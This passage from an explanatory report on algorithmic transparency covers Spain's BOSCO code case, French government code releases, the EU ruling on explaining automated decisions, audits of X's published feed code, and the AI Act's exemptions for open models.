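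The central administrative court dismissed Civio's claim in December 2021, and the Audiencia Nacional, a higher court, upheld that decision in April 2024. Both courts relied on intellectual property and the security reports. They also held that Civio did not need the code to protect anyone's rights. They considered BOSCO only a tool within an administrative procedure, and reasoned that an applicant who disagreed with the result could challenge it before a judge, who would compare her circumstances with the law.

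Civio replied that the program was in effect the regulation, since it translated the legal rules into code and applied them to each applicant without any official intervening. As a fallback, it asked for only the code that makes the decision. This would have left out the code for logins and database connections, where an attacker would probably find the most useful flaws. The lower courts rejected this request because Civio had made it too late. The government's lawyers later argued before the Tribunal Supremo that the security and property objections covered the whole application, and that Civio had not identified any part that could safely be released.

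### How the Supreme Court weighed the objections

The Tribunal Supremo started from Spain's 2013 transparency law, which allows a public body to limit access only if the limit is justified and proportionate in the particular case, and requires it to consider whether there is a greater interest in disclosure. Earlier judgments had required courts to read these limits strictly. The judges called access to public information a constitutional right, though not one of the "fundamental" rights that the Spanish constitution protects most strongly. They derived from it a principle of algorithmic transparency, which requires public bodies to disclose the basic features of their automated systems. This "may require" access to the source code, so the court did not create a general duty to publish code.

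Civio argued that the government could not raise new objections in court after the transparency council had ruled on the original ones. The judges disagreed, so they had to consider security as well as intellectual property.

According to Civio's account of the ruling, the judges favoured access partly because BOSCO decides automatically and gives no reasons. They also considered the "multiplier effect" of an error in the program, since a faulty line of code can deny the discount to thousands of applicants, while an official who misreads a form harms only one. The people affected are by definition poor or otherwise vulnerable, and the court noted that no independent authority supervises such programs.

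The judges gave the government's intellectual property little weight in comparison. They wrote that the government had pointed to a "mere risk of potential harm" without explaining what the harm would be. They considered the protection weaker when a public administration owns the software, and weaker still when the software is not for sale. This reasoning fits BOSCO well, but it would apply less strongly to a program that an agency licenses from a private firm, whose business might depend on keeping the code from competitors.

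The court accepted that publishing code can create security risks, but found that the lower courts had relied on the experts' general assertions without weighing the risk in this case. If the mere possibility of an undiscovered flaw were enough, public security would always block the release of government programs. The judges added that developers can generally foresee the risks of disclosure and design the software to withstand them. Independent scrutiny can also "help to reveal unnoticed vulnerabilities" so that the administration can correct them. The judges cited Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app during the pandemic, as an example.

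The judges called both this last benefit and the government's risks hypothetical. The Heartbleed flaw, which went unnoticed in public code, supports their caution about the benefit. AI tools such as Anthropic's now make it easier to find flaws in published code, but attackers could use similar ones. A ministry can use the same tools on its code before releasing it, so the risk now depends partly on how much checking it does first.

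FSFE reports another reason, which is that the source code contains no personal data about applicants. This answers the claim that disclosure would itself breach their privacy. But the response to the fear that an attacker could use the code to reach the databases behind it has to depend mostly on the argument about secure design.

Spanish legal scholars disagree about how much the judgment changes. Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, reports that one colleague called it a milestone and another "más ruido que nueces", roughly "much ado about nothing". Wisner Glusko leans towards the first view. Spanish law already required public bodies to name who is responsible for programming, supervising and, where appropriate, auditing an automated system and its source code. The judgment adds to these internal checks by giving an outside organisation the means to make its own.

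### Has anyone seen the code?

The government had still not handed over the code at the end of 2025, according to Civio's management report for that year, and Civio planned to spend part of 2026 enforcing the judgment. In August 2026, Civio's case page offered the functional analysis, test cases and court documents for download, but had no record that the code had been delivered, so nobody outside the administration can yet say whether BOSCO contains errors beyond those Civio reported in 2019.

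Such delays are not unusual in Spain. In 2025 Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that central government had failed to obey since 2015, and another 942 at regional and local level. Most were not court judgments, so they may be easier to ignore, but they suggest that winning a right to information does not guarantee receiving it.

The version of the code that the ministry eventually delivers also matters. Civio asked for the code in use in September 2018, and the rules have changed since. For example, people who receive Spain's minimum living income, a benefit created in 2020, now qualify regardless of income. The current code could show whether BOSCO treats widows correctly today, but to find out why it refused a particular widow in 2018, an expert would need the version that ran then and the data it received about her.

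### Code that France published

France went further than Spain by naming source code in its law. FSFE notes that the Digital Republic Law of 2016 lists it among the administrative documents that authorities must release in certain circumstances, although French courts have since blocked some requests. Other countries provide less access. FSFE describes a Dutch case in which a volunteer failed to obtain the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates.

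Two French releases from 2016 show how a government can publish code that outsiders struggle to use. The education ministry ran Admission Post-Bac, a platform that matched school leavers with places in higher education. A student association, Droits des lycéens, asked for its code because applicants could not tell why the system had turned them down. The ministry supplied a printout, which reached the public as scanned PDFs, so volunteers had to convert the images to text before they could search or test the program. The code consisted of instructions for a database that the ministry did not release.

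Readers could still learn from the code how the platform ranked applicants for oversubscribed university courses, including its use of a random draw to break ties. A rejected student could find out that luck might have played a part, but she could not confirm her own rank, because it depended on the other applicants' data and on the draw.

Parcoursup, which replaced the platform in 2018, shows a different limit. The government published the code of the central procedure that sends out offers and moves students up the waiting lists. But that procedure relies on each university's ranking of the applicants for its own courses, often made using spreadsheets and locally chosen criteria. A student ranked 900th for 200 places can use the published code to see how the platform handled the list, but not why she was ranked so low. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council held that after each admissions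 round, universities must publish the criteria they used and the extent to which they relied on algorithms.

The tax authority's income-tax program seems easier to check, since tax is a calculation with one right answer and each taxpayer knows the figures on their own return. The authority published the code in 2016, after a court ruled in favour of a researcher who wanted it. The program is written in M, a language the authority created for this purpose around 1990. M code is mostly formulas, and a patient reader can compare many of them with the tax law.

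Yet nobody outside the authority could use the published files to compute a household's tax reliably. There was no public tool for running M, and the authority had withheld another part of the program, written in C, for security reasons. That part ran the published formulas several times with different inputs and combined the results, as some tax rules require. Suppose the law limits a household's total benefit from tax breaks to €10,000. The program has to compute the tax without the tax breaks, say €15,000, and again with them, say €4,000. The tax breaks have saved the household €11,000, which is €1,000 over the limit, so it owes €5,000. Someone who ran the formulas only once would get €4,000 and might wrongly accuse the authority of overcharging.

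The computer scientists Denis Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko worked out how M behaves and built Mlang, an open-source tool that translates it into modern languages. They also wrote a replacement for the missing part and tested the result against the tax authority's private test cases, which they could do only because the authority cooperated. The authority later decided to move to Mlang because its old system had become difficult to maintain.

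This is the best outcome of any of these releases, and publication made it possible. But specialists in programming languages needed years to turn the published code into a program that anyone could run. An ordinary taxpayer benefits indirectly, when a researcher or tax adviser uses the reconstructed program to check the official one.

### Does a refused applicant need the code?

The Spanish government's lawyers argued that a refused applicant does not need the source code. The law sets out the conditions for the discount, they said, so she has to prove that she meets them, and whether the program malfunctioned is irrelevant. This is largely right for a single applicant with good documents. The widow could win her discount by showing a consumer authority her pension papers and the decree, just as a taxpayer can dispute a bill without running M.

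In practice, this is hard for her. BOSCO gives no reasons, so she has to guess which condition she supposedly failed. The lower courts assumed that she could challenge an administrative decision in the ordinary administrative courts. But El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, a legal commentary from August 2026, treats BOSCO's answer as only a step towards the supplier's private act of applying or refusing the discount, and concludes that her remedies lie in consumer law. The Supreme Court was not reviewing any individual refusal, as the commentary also stresses, so Civio's victory did not get any applicant her money back.

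A reason would be more useful to her than the code. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what such a reason must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated CK a poor risk. CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which entitles people subject to such automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Unlike the AI Act's right to an explanation, this right already applies.

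The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to CK's data to produce the score. The agency could not satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because the regulation requires information to be concise and intelligible. The explanation is meant to let people understand a decision well enough to contest it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

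The invented bank from the earlier sections can give that kind of explanation. Using weight file B, it estimated a 34% risk for the applicant who had moved house four times in five years, and refused him. If he had moved only twice and everything else had stayed the same, z would have been −1.55 and his risk about 18%, below the bank's limit of 20%. The bank can tell him, "You would have got the loan with two moves instead of four." He could act on that, for example by pointing out that two of the moves were within the same student residence, or by complaining that the bank penalises tenants. The ten lines of code and five weights contain the same information, but he would have to do the calculation himself.

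Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and an Austrian law generally excluded access where it would endanger a company's trade secrets. The Court ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Spanish judges also refused to let secrecy prevail automatically, though their case concerned a different right, which anyone can use and not only the person affected.

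Neither court treated code and explanations as substitutes. The EU judges found a formula insufficient as an explanation to CK, but that finding does not settle whether an expert should see it for other purposes. Someone has to be able to check that an explanation is true, and the person who receives it usually can't. If a supplier told the widow that her income was too high, she could dispute the figure or the rule. But she could not know that BOSCO had given thousands of other widows the same answer, and correcting her case would leave the program unchanged.

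## What did X's published feed code let outsiders check?

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed several times since March 2023. The feed chooses posts for each user from accounts the user follows and accounts the user doesn't follow. Unlike BOSCO, which applies rules that officials wrote, X's feed relies mainly on trained models that predict how each user will react to a post. Outsiders have learned from the code which mechanisms X built, but much less about how strongly each one affects what people see.

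### The releases

Twitter first released its feed code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. In a blog post, Twitter said its goal was "full transparency" for users about how its systems work. Musk promised that any interested person could "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The company withheld its training data and model weights. It also left out code that it thought would compromise users' safety and privacy or help bad actors, according to a statement quoted by Social Media Today.

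X uses the word "weights" for both the weights its models learned and the ranking weights the company sets. Ranking weights determine, for example, how much a predicted reply counts compared with a predicted like. They are therefore configuration, like the invented bank's 20% limit, and X could publish them without releasing a model or anyone's data.

Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. The public repository, called "the-algorithm", has received only two substantive updates since then, in July 2023 and September 2025. The 2025 update added 65,319 lines, including code that connects the feed to Grok, the language model made by Musk's AI company, xAI.

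In January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a separate repository, "x-algorithm". Its introduction, reproduced in *X For You Feed Algorithm*, describes a feed that ranks everything with a model based on Grok's design. Musk called the algorithm "dumb" but said "at least you can see us struggle to make it better". X left out the ranking weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

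Musk had also promised a new version every four weeks. The next major update took about 16 weeks, and the one after that took another 13.

| Release | Repository | Main contents | Ranking weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | the-algorithm | Code for finding, ranking and filtering posts | Published in a separate file |
| September 2025 | the-algorithm | Rebuilt feed, connections to Grok | 30 settings, all with a default of 0.0 |
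| January 2026 | x-algorithm | Rewritten feed with a Grok-based ranking model | Withheld |
| May 2026 | x-algorithm | Placement of ads, classification of posts, more sources of posts | Still missing |
| August 2026 | x-algorithm | Visibility filters and ranking configuration | Published |

The August release was by far the most informative. It contained the ranking weights in actual use and the code for deciding whether to hide a post, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian-language news report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The published code base grew to between ten and fifteen times its previous size, according to TechCrunch figures cited in PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said the company wanted people to audit and criticise the ranking code.

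### Ranking two posts

The model estimates, for one viewer and one post, the probability of each possible reaction. The program multiplies each probability by its ranking weight and adds the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here the p's are the probabilities and the w's are the ranking weights. The feed shows posts with higher scores first, subject to later adjustments.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter stored the 2023 weights separately from the code because it changed them often, so it had to publish them separately. Twitter replaced the weights file soon after the release. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces the new values from the repository, and the website *Engagement Weight Calculator* gives the weight for replies.

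Suppose a viewer could see either of two posts. Post A is a holiday photo, which people tend to like and scroll past. Post B is a provocative question. The probabilities below are invented, and the table leaves out some less important reactions.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20%, adds 0.100 | 4%, adds 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1 | 3%, adds 0.030 | 1%, adds 0.010 |
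| Reply | 13.5 | 1%, adds 0.135 | 5%, adds 0.675 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | 0.1%, adds 0.075 | 0.4%, adds 0.300 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | 0.1%, subtracts 0.074 | 0.4%, subtracts 0.296 |
| Score | | 0.266 | 0.709 |

Post B ranks first, even though the viewer is five times as likely to like post A and four times as likely to reject post B. Anyone who thinks a feed should not favour provocation can see from the weights what to object to.

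Press accounts often get these numbers wrong. A 2023 analysis from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, equated a reply with 27 retweets, and Engadget repeated the figure in 2026. A reply actually counts for 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets, because its weight is 13.5, while a like's is 0.5 and a retweet's is 1. CSMaP correctly equated a reply that the author responds to with 75 retweets.

In the 2025 release, all 30 ranking weights default to 0.0, and X's servers load the real values when the program runs. With the defaults, both posts score zero. If X had set the four positive weights to 1 and the negative one to −10, post A would score 0.231 and post B 0.064, reversing the 2023 order. An outsider with the complete 2025 code could not tell which post a viewer would see first.

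The August 2026 release restored this information for the newer system. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. On likes and replies alone, post A would score 0.15 and post B 0.27. But the program adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. If this increase applied only to post A, post A would score 0.30 and come first.

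Even with these weights, an outsider cannot calculate a real person's feed, because the probabilities come from a model that uses the viewer's history. Narayanan considers the data much more important than the code. He thinks two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

### Auditing the 2025 release

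Bekavac and Mayer (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen, examined how far an outsider could audit the feed using the 2025 repository. Few algorithm audits inspect source code directly; in a review they cite, only one of 176 did.

The repository covers dozens of services and runs to roughly 615,000 lines, most of them written in Scala or Java. The researchers could not read it all, so they started at the finished timeline and worked backwards. For each component that affected the timeline, they looked for the code or data that supplied it, then for whatever supplied that, until they found the origin or the next source was not in the repository. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references and verified every claim about the code themselves.

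Bekavac and Mayer also checked whether the feed could reach each piece of code, because programmers often leave old code in place after they stop using it. The 2025 feed starts from a single main pipeline (a configured sequence of steps), but the repository still contained three pipelines from 2023. Bekavac and Mayer set aside any code that the main pipeline never called.

They then sorted the remaining components by how much a reader could learn about them:

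| Class | What the reader can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The rule that removes posts older than 48 hours |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | The 30 ranking weights |
| Interface only | That the program calls another service, and what it gets back | Grok's labels for posts |
| Opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts |

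Bekavac and Mayer illustrated the classes by following one reply through the system. A subscriber with X's paid blue checkmark wrote the reply, and it is a candidate for the feed of someone who does not follow that subscriber.

A service called tweet-mixer first finds the reply. It can draw on about 35 sources of posts from strangers, but settings outside the code determine which ones run. The program then checks that the reply is less than 48 hours old, is not a duplicate and has not already appeared in the viewer's feed. A reader can fully verify these rules because the conditions and numbers are in the code.

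Next, the program collects information about the reply. It gets the author's checkmark status from X's user database and, from another service, a score for how closely the reply matches the viewer's interests. If X has switched on the Grok layer, the program also attaches Grok's labels. The repository contains the code that requests this information, but not the code for the services that supply it.

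A model called Navi, also missing from the release, predicts 15 kinds of reaction. The program combines these predictions into a score using the unknown ranking weights. It then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. A score of 0.8 would fall to 0.45. But these multipliers are defaults too, and X may use others.

If X has enabled them, four filters then remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. An expert can read the filters but cannot find out what Grok counts as spam. Finally, the program inserts advertisements and other material at fixed positions among the remaining posts. One of these items, a video carousel, comes from a product whose code X did not release.

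The reader can therefore follow the reply from beginning to end and still not know whether the viewer would see it.

### Missing components and leftover code

Across the whole system, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 "dead-ends", meaning things that the running code depends on but the release does not contain:

- Two ranking models, Navi and an alternative called Phoenix.
- The services behind the interest-similarity scores, and the data and settings behind an author's reputation score.
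- The model and prompts that produce Grok's labels, the definitions of those labels, and the identifiers for Grok's topic categories.
- The sources of the evergreen table and of an index of evergreen videos.
- The source of three kinds of verification status other than the paid one.
- The video product behind the carousel.
- The actual ranking weights, and the switches that turn components such as the Grok layer on or off.

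X selects some posts and videos as "evergreen" and gives them extra channels for reaching users. The release contains no criteria for this selection, although the channels added in 2025 are off by default.

Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that if they had not checked for unused code, they would have reported mechanisms X no longer runs. The leftover 2023 files refer to 36 parameters that the 2025 release never defines. X had defined all of them in July 2023 and the new feed does not use them, but a reader could mistake them for more missing components. They include filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links, so a reader who found only those references might have reported that X was secretly suppressing its competitors.

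They checked only the pipeline registered in the published code, and X may run something else. They could not see which settings were active or how often any filter removed a post. They also did not analyse the newer repository, so their finding about missing ranking weights does not apply to the August 2026 release. X's help pages still referred to the older repository, which leaves outsiders unsure which one describes the feed they see.

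X could close some of the gaps easily. Bekavac and Mayer suggest publishing the settings in use, marking code that no longer runs and updating the repository whenever the live system changes. Grok's labels are harder to check, because a language model may label the same post differently the second time. Auditors would need the labels X stored as well as the model and its prompts.

### What readers did establish

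The most important discovery from the 2023 code was that Twitter boosted posts by paying users. It multiplied a post's score by 4 if the author subscribed to Twitter Blue and the viewer followed the author, and by 2 if the author subscribed but the viewer did not follow them. In the earlier example, post A scored 0.266 and lost to post B. If A's author had subscribed, A would have scored 1.064 and beaten B for a viewer who followed the author, but only 0.532, still below B, for a viewer who did not.

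Narayanan warned against reading these numbers as a two- to fourfold increase in audience. A higher score leads to more reactions, which affect later scores, so the actual gain in reach could be smaller or larger than that, depending on the post and the viewer. Only Twitter could measure it. He also observed that Twitter could have announced the boost without publishing the code. But it had not done so for ordinary posts, and the code gave outsiders something specific to ask about.

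The 2025 code no longer applies the explicit boost. The author's checkmark status is still an input to Navi, so paying might raise a post's score, lower it or make no difference. To find out, someone with access to the model would have to score the same posts with the checkmark switched on and off.

Readers also found that Grok could label posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this, since no filter or ranking step uses the label. But the program can record how many posts of each kind it served to an identified viewer. That logging is off by default, and readers cannot tell from the code whether X turned it on or what other services do with the records.

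*A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the August 2026 code applies stricter visibility checks to posts from strangers than to posts from accounts the viewer follows, so X can hide a post from most people and still show it to the author's followers. The code also contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, with the relevant law quoted above it.

Facts like these go out of date. The 2025 code removed every candidate post older than 48 hours. Engadget reported a one-day limit in the January 2026 version, and by August the limit varied by the source of the post. Each description was reasonable for its version, but a user reading about the "48-hour rule" now would be misled.

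A user who suspects that X is hiding their posts may get more use from another part of the August release, a settings page called "Under the Hood". Pensler explains in *Auf GitHub* that the page provides a file describing how the ranking system has affected the user's account and posts. Only people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can use it. Like the explanations in the Dun & Bradstreet case, the file addresses one person's situation, and that person still has to trust the company that produced it.

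### What experiments found without the code

The best evidence on the feed's political effects came from an experiment that needed neither the code nor X's cooperation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Nature, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users in the summer of 2023 to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. They paid participants to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

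Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. The experiment found no significant effect on which party people supported or on hostility between parties.

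Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and those who switched it off kept following the same accounts as before. Their chronological feeds therefore still contained posts from accounts the algorithm had led them to. But people who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment may also have differed from the rest in ways the surveys did not measure.

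To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers asked some participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

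Twitter had published its code a few months earlier, but nobody could have derived these percentages from it. A ranking formula without any political term can still promote one side if the model has learned that users react more to that side's posts. The experiment could not establish whether the difference came from the model, the ranking weights, the choice of candidate posts or the boost for subscribers. A researcher with access to X's systems could learn more by combining code review with experiments, for example by setting the subscriber boost to 1, ranking the same posts again and measuring how much of the difference disappeared.

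The experiment's estimates of effects on opinion come from about 1,200 people who used the chronological feed at the start, and the margins of error are wide. The effect on views of the Trump investigations, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The researchers relied on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed. The results also describe the 2023 feed, which X has since rebuilt.

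Bekavac and Mayer cite other studies that found political effects with different methods. Twitter's own research found that the algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the left in six of the seven countries studied. An audit that used artificial accounts during the 2024 US presidential election found a right-leaning bias in new users' default feeds. Both found an effect in the same direction as the Nature study did, though not necessarily with the same cause.

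### Why the EU still fined X

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The decision concerned three duties, and publishing the feed's code would not have fulfilled any of them.

The first was the duty not to deceive users through the design of the service. The Commission objected to the blue checkmark, which Twitter once gave to accounts it had verified as authentic and notable. The checkmark still suggests verification, but X sells it to subscribers, so it may only show that someone has paid. Publishing the ranking code would not make the checkmark less misleading.

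The other breaches concerned X's advertising repository, the public record of advertisements that large platforms must maintain, and researchers' access to data. Code for placing advertisements does not record which advertisements X showed. A researcher who wants to measure how a false story spread needs the posts and the reactions to them, not the program that ranked the posts. In his essay on the 2023 release, Narayanan noted that Twitter had dismissed its algorithmic transparency team and had recently all but ended the limited research that outsiders could do through its data service, which left them with less of the data they needed to study the published code's effects.

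The law requires X to explain the main parameters of its feed's recommendations in plain language, offer a version that does not use profiling, and assess risks such as harm to elections. Publishing the code, which X did voluntarily, does not in itself fulfil any of these duties. The Commission has separate powers to demand explanations of the system.

The 2023 code release was relevant to the dispute over the checkmark because it showed that the badge had once given its buyers higher scores, though the fine was not about ranking. BEUC, the consumer federation, argues that X may have to label posts as advertisements if a paid subscription boosts them. A regulator would need access to Navi or its successor to determine whether the current feed still gives paying users an advantage.

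### Does publication help people game the feed?

When a platform publishes its ranking rules, people can write posts to suit them. After X's January 2026 release, one thread of advice on reaching a larger audience received more than 350,000 views, although X had withheld the ranking weights. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that people giving such advice "can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released".

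The August release gave outsiders more to work with. *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) advises musicians on videos, replies and links, and *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) passes on similar advice to marketers. *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* (Malk) warns readers that one report could destroy a post.

That warning is wrong because the formula multiplies the weight for a report by the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, not by the number of reports already made. The weight is −234, so if the model puts that probability at one in 100,000, the report term subtracts only 0.00234. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes spread because the weight for a report is 468 times the size of the weight for a like. X has added a long comment to the code to correct this mistake.

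Someone who understands the formula correctly can still try to exploit it. The simplest method is to write posts that provoke replies, as post B does. This may make the feed worse, but critics can also use the published weights to argue that X should count replies less. When the weights are secret, experienced marketers can still learn by trial and error that provocation works, while everyone else has less evidence for objecting to how the feed rewards it.

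The objection is more convincing for filters against spam and coordinated manipulation. A spammer who knows the exact threshold for removal can stay just below it, and users gain little from knowing the number. Bekavac and Mayer accept this as a reason for some secrecy, but point out that outsiders cannot tell from the release whether that reason justifies any particular omission. X could give such thresholds to auditors in confidence and still publish how often its filters remove legitimate posts.

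X has weakened its own case for keeping the ranking weights secret. It published them in 2023, withheld them for security reasons in January 2026 and published them again seven months later. Narayanan thought that platforms could counter gaming by detecting it and by making their algorithms harder to manipulate, though he doubted that Twitter still had enough engineers to do so. In 2023, he thought it was too early to tell whether the release had made manipulation easier. Marketing advice published since then shows that people are trying to manipulate the ranking, but it isn't evidence that their attempts work.

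## Does the law excuse open models from documentation duties?

X published its feed's code, but that did not release it from any duty under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act does relax some duties for open releases, mainly for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. A provider that releases such a model openly is exempt from two of its four basic duties. But the exemption depends on publishing the weights rather than the source code, and it excludes the models the Act treats as most dangerous.

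### Which duties fall away

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
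- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, following the AI Office's template.

Article 53(2) removes the first two duties for open models. Article 54(6) (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website) also frees their providers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

The exemption mostly affects regulators and business customers, because neither of the first two duties would have given the public a document. An authority can still ask questions, since Article 53(3) requires all providers to cooperate, but the provider of an open model need not have documentation ready. A software firm that builds the model into a loan system may also lack information it needs. Its system is high-risk, so it will have to document how it used the model, but the model's provider no longer has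 to supply the information.

Open models still need the copyright policy and the training summary because an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*. (Recitals are the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law.) A novelist cannot tell from a model's weights whether a company trained it on her books, but she might be able to tell from a summary that names the main collections of text used in training.

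The 2026 Omnibus did not amend the exemption in Article 53(2). The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks every amended passage, and that paragraph is unmarked.

### What counts as open

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the conditions and intends to enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

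The first condition is a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the provider gets no exemption. The Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, restrict companies with more than a certain number of users, or require a separate licence for some commercial uses. Meta's Llama licences appear to fail this condition because they require a company to seek separate permission if it had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. The Commission's guidelines do not name Meta, however.

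Some restrictions are acceptable. A provider can require attribution, verify users' identities before a download, or prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the prohibition is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups.

The provider also must not make money from access to the model. The Commission takes this condition from Recital 103, as it is not in Article 53(2). A model that is free for universities but not for businesses fails this condition. So does one that people can use only on a website with advertisements, or only by handing over personal data that the provider uses for anything beyond security. The provider may still sell optional support.

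Finally, the provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture (how its layers and calculations fit together) and usage. The usage information must cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system. All of this must be clear enough for others to use and modify the model.

The list does not include the code that trained the model, the training data or the results of safety tests. The legislators nevertheless presumed that models meeting these conditions are transparent. They wrote in *Recital 102*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that such models "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness". Published weights let an expert run a model and study its behaviour, but the expert can't tell how the provider chose the data or which dangerous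 abilities it tested for.

### Why the riskiest models get no exemption

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause widespread harm in the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3.1 model, so that model would fall outside the exemption even under a fully open licence.

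The only reason Recital 104 gives is that being transparent and openly licensed is not enough to excuse a systemic-risk model. The duties suggest a fuller reason. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of systemic-risk models, open or not, must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security. Publishing weights fulfils neither duty, and may make both more urgent, since a provider cannot recall copies already downloaded.

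Anyone can modify an open model, so the Commission also had to decide when doing so makes someone a provider with duties of their own. Its rough guide is whether the modification uses more than one third of the computation that trained the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, someone who adapts it becomes a provider only by using more than 2 × 10²⁴, and then has to document only the modification. The Commission expects few people to reach this threshold at present. Most adapted versions of open models will therefore have no provider responsible for documenting the changes, even if a modification that used little computation has altered the model's behaviour.

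### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) separately exempts AI systems, the finished products that people use, from the Act if they are released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibited practices, or require the notices in Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The 2026 consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, keeps the same wording, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to it.

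This provision would not help the invented bank. Even if the bank published its ten-line scoring program and both weight files under an open licence, the system would still be high-risk because it assesses people's credit. The provision does help someone who gives away a program that sorts holiday photos, for example, but that person would have had very few duties under the Act anyway.

inno3's *Open Source and AI*, by a French consultancy, calls the exclusion "largely formal". It points to the surviving duties on copyright and training summaries, though those apply to models rather than systems. The stronger reason is that Article 2(12) keeps nearly every system on which the Act places heavy duties.

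Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists another exemption, in Article 25(4). Suppliers of components for high-risk systems normally have to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and help it needs. People who publish open-source tools do not, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A volunteer who maintains a free statistics library therefore needs no such agreement with a firm that uses it in a bank's high-risk system, and the firm must document the library's role itself.

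### Three releases compared

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose language model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, below the systemic-risk threshold, and is deciding what to publish.

| Release | Does it meet Article 53(2)? | Duties that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training code alone, under an open licence | No, because the weights are missing | All four |
| Weights alone, for research use only | No, because the licence forbids commercial use and the architecture and usage information are missing | All four |
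| Code, weights and data, under an open licence | Yes, if the company also explains the architecture and usage and does not charge for access | Copyright policy and training summary |

The legal exemption is only loosely related to how much outsiders can learn from a release. Researchers could run many tests on the weights in the second release if they knew the architecture, yet the company would get no exemption. The third release lets them check the data for errors and, if they can afford the computing power, retrain the model. The company must still write a training summary, which is useful even when the data is published because few authors could search terabytes of text for their own books.

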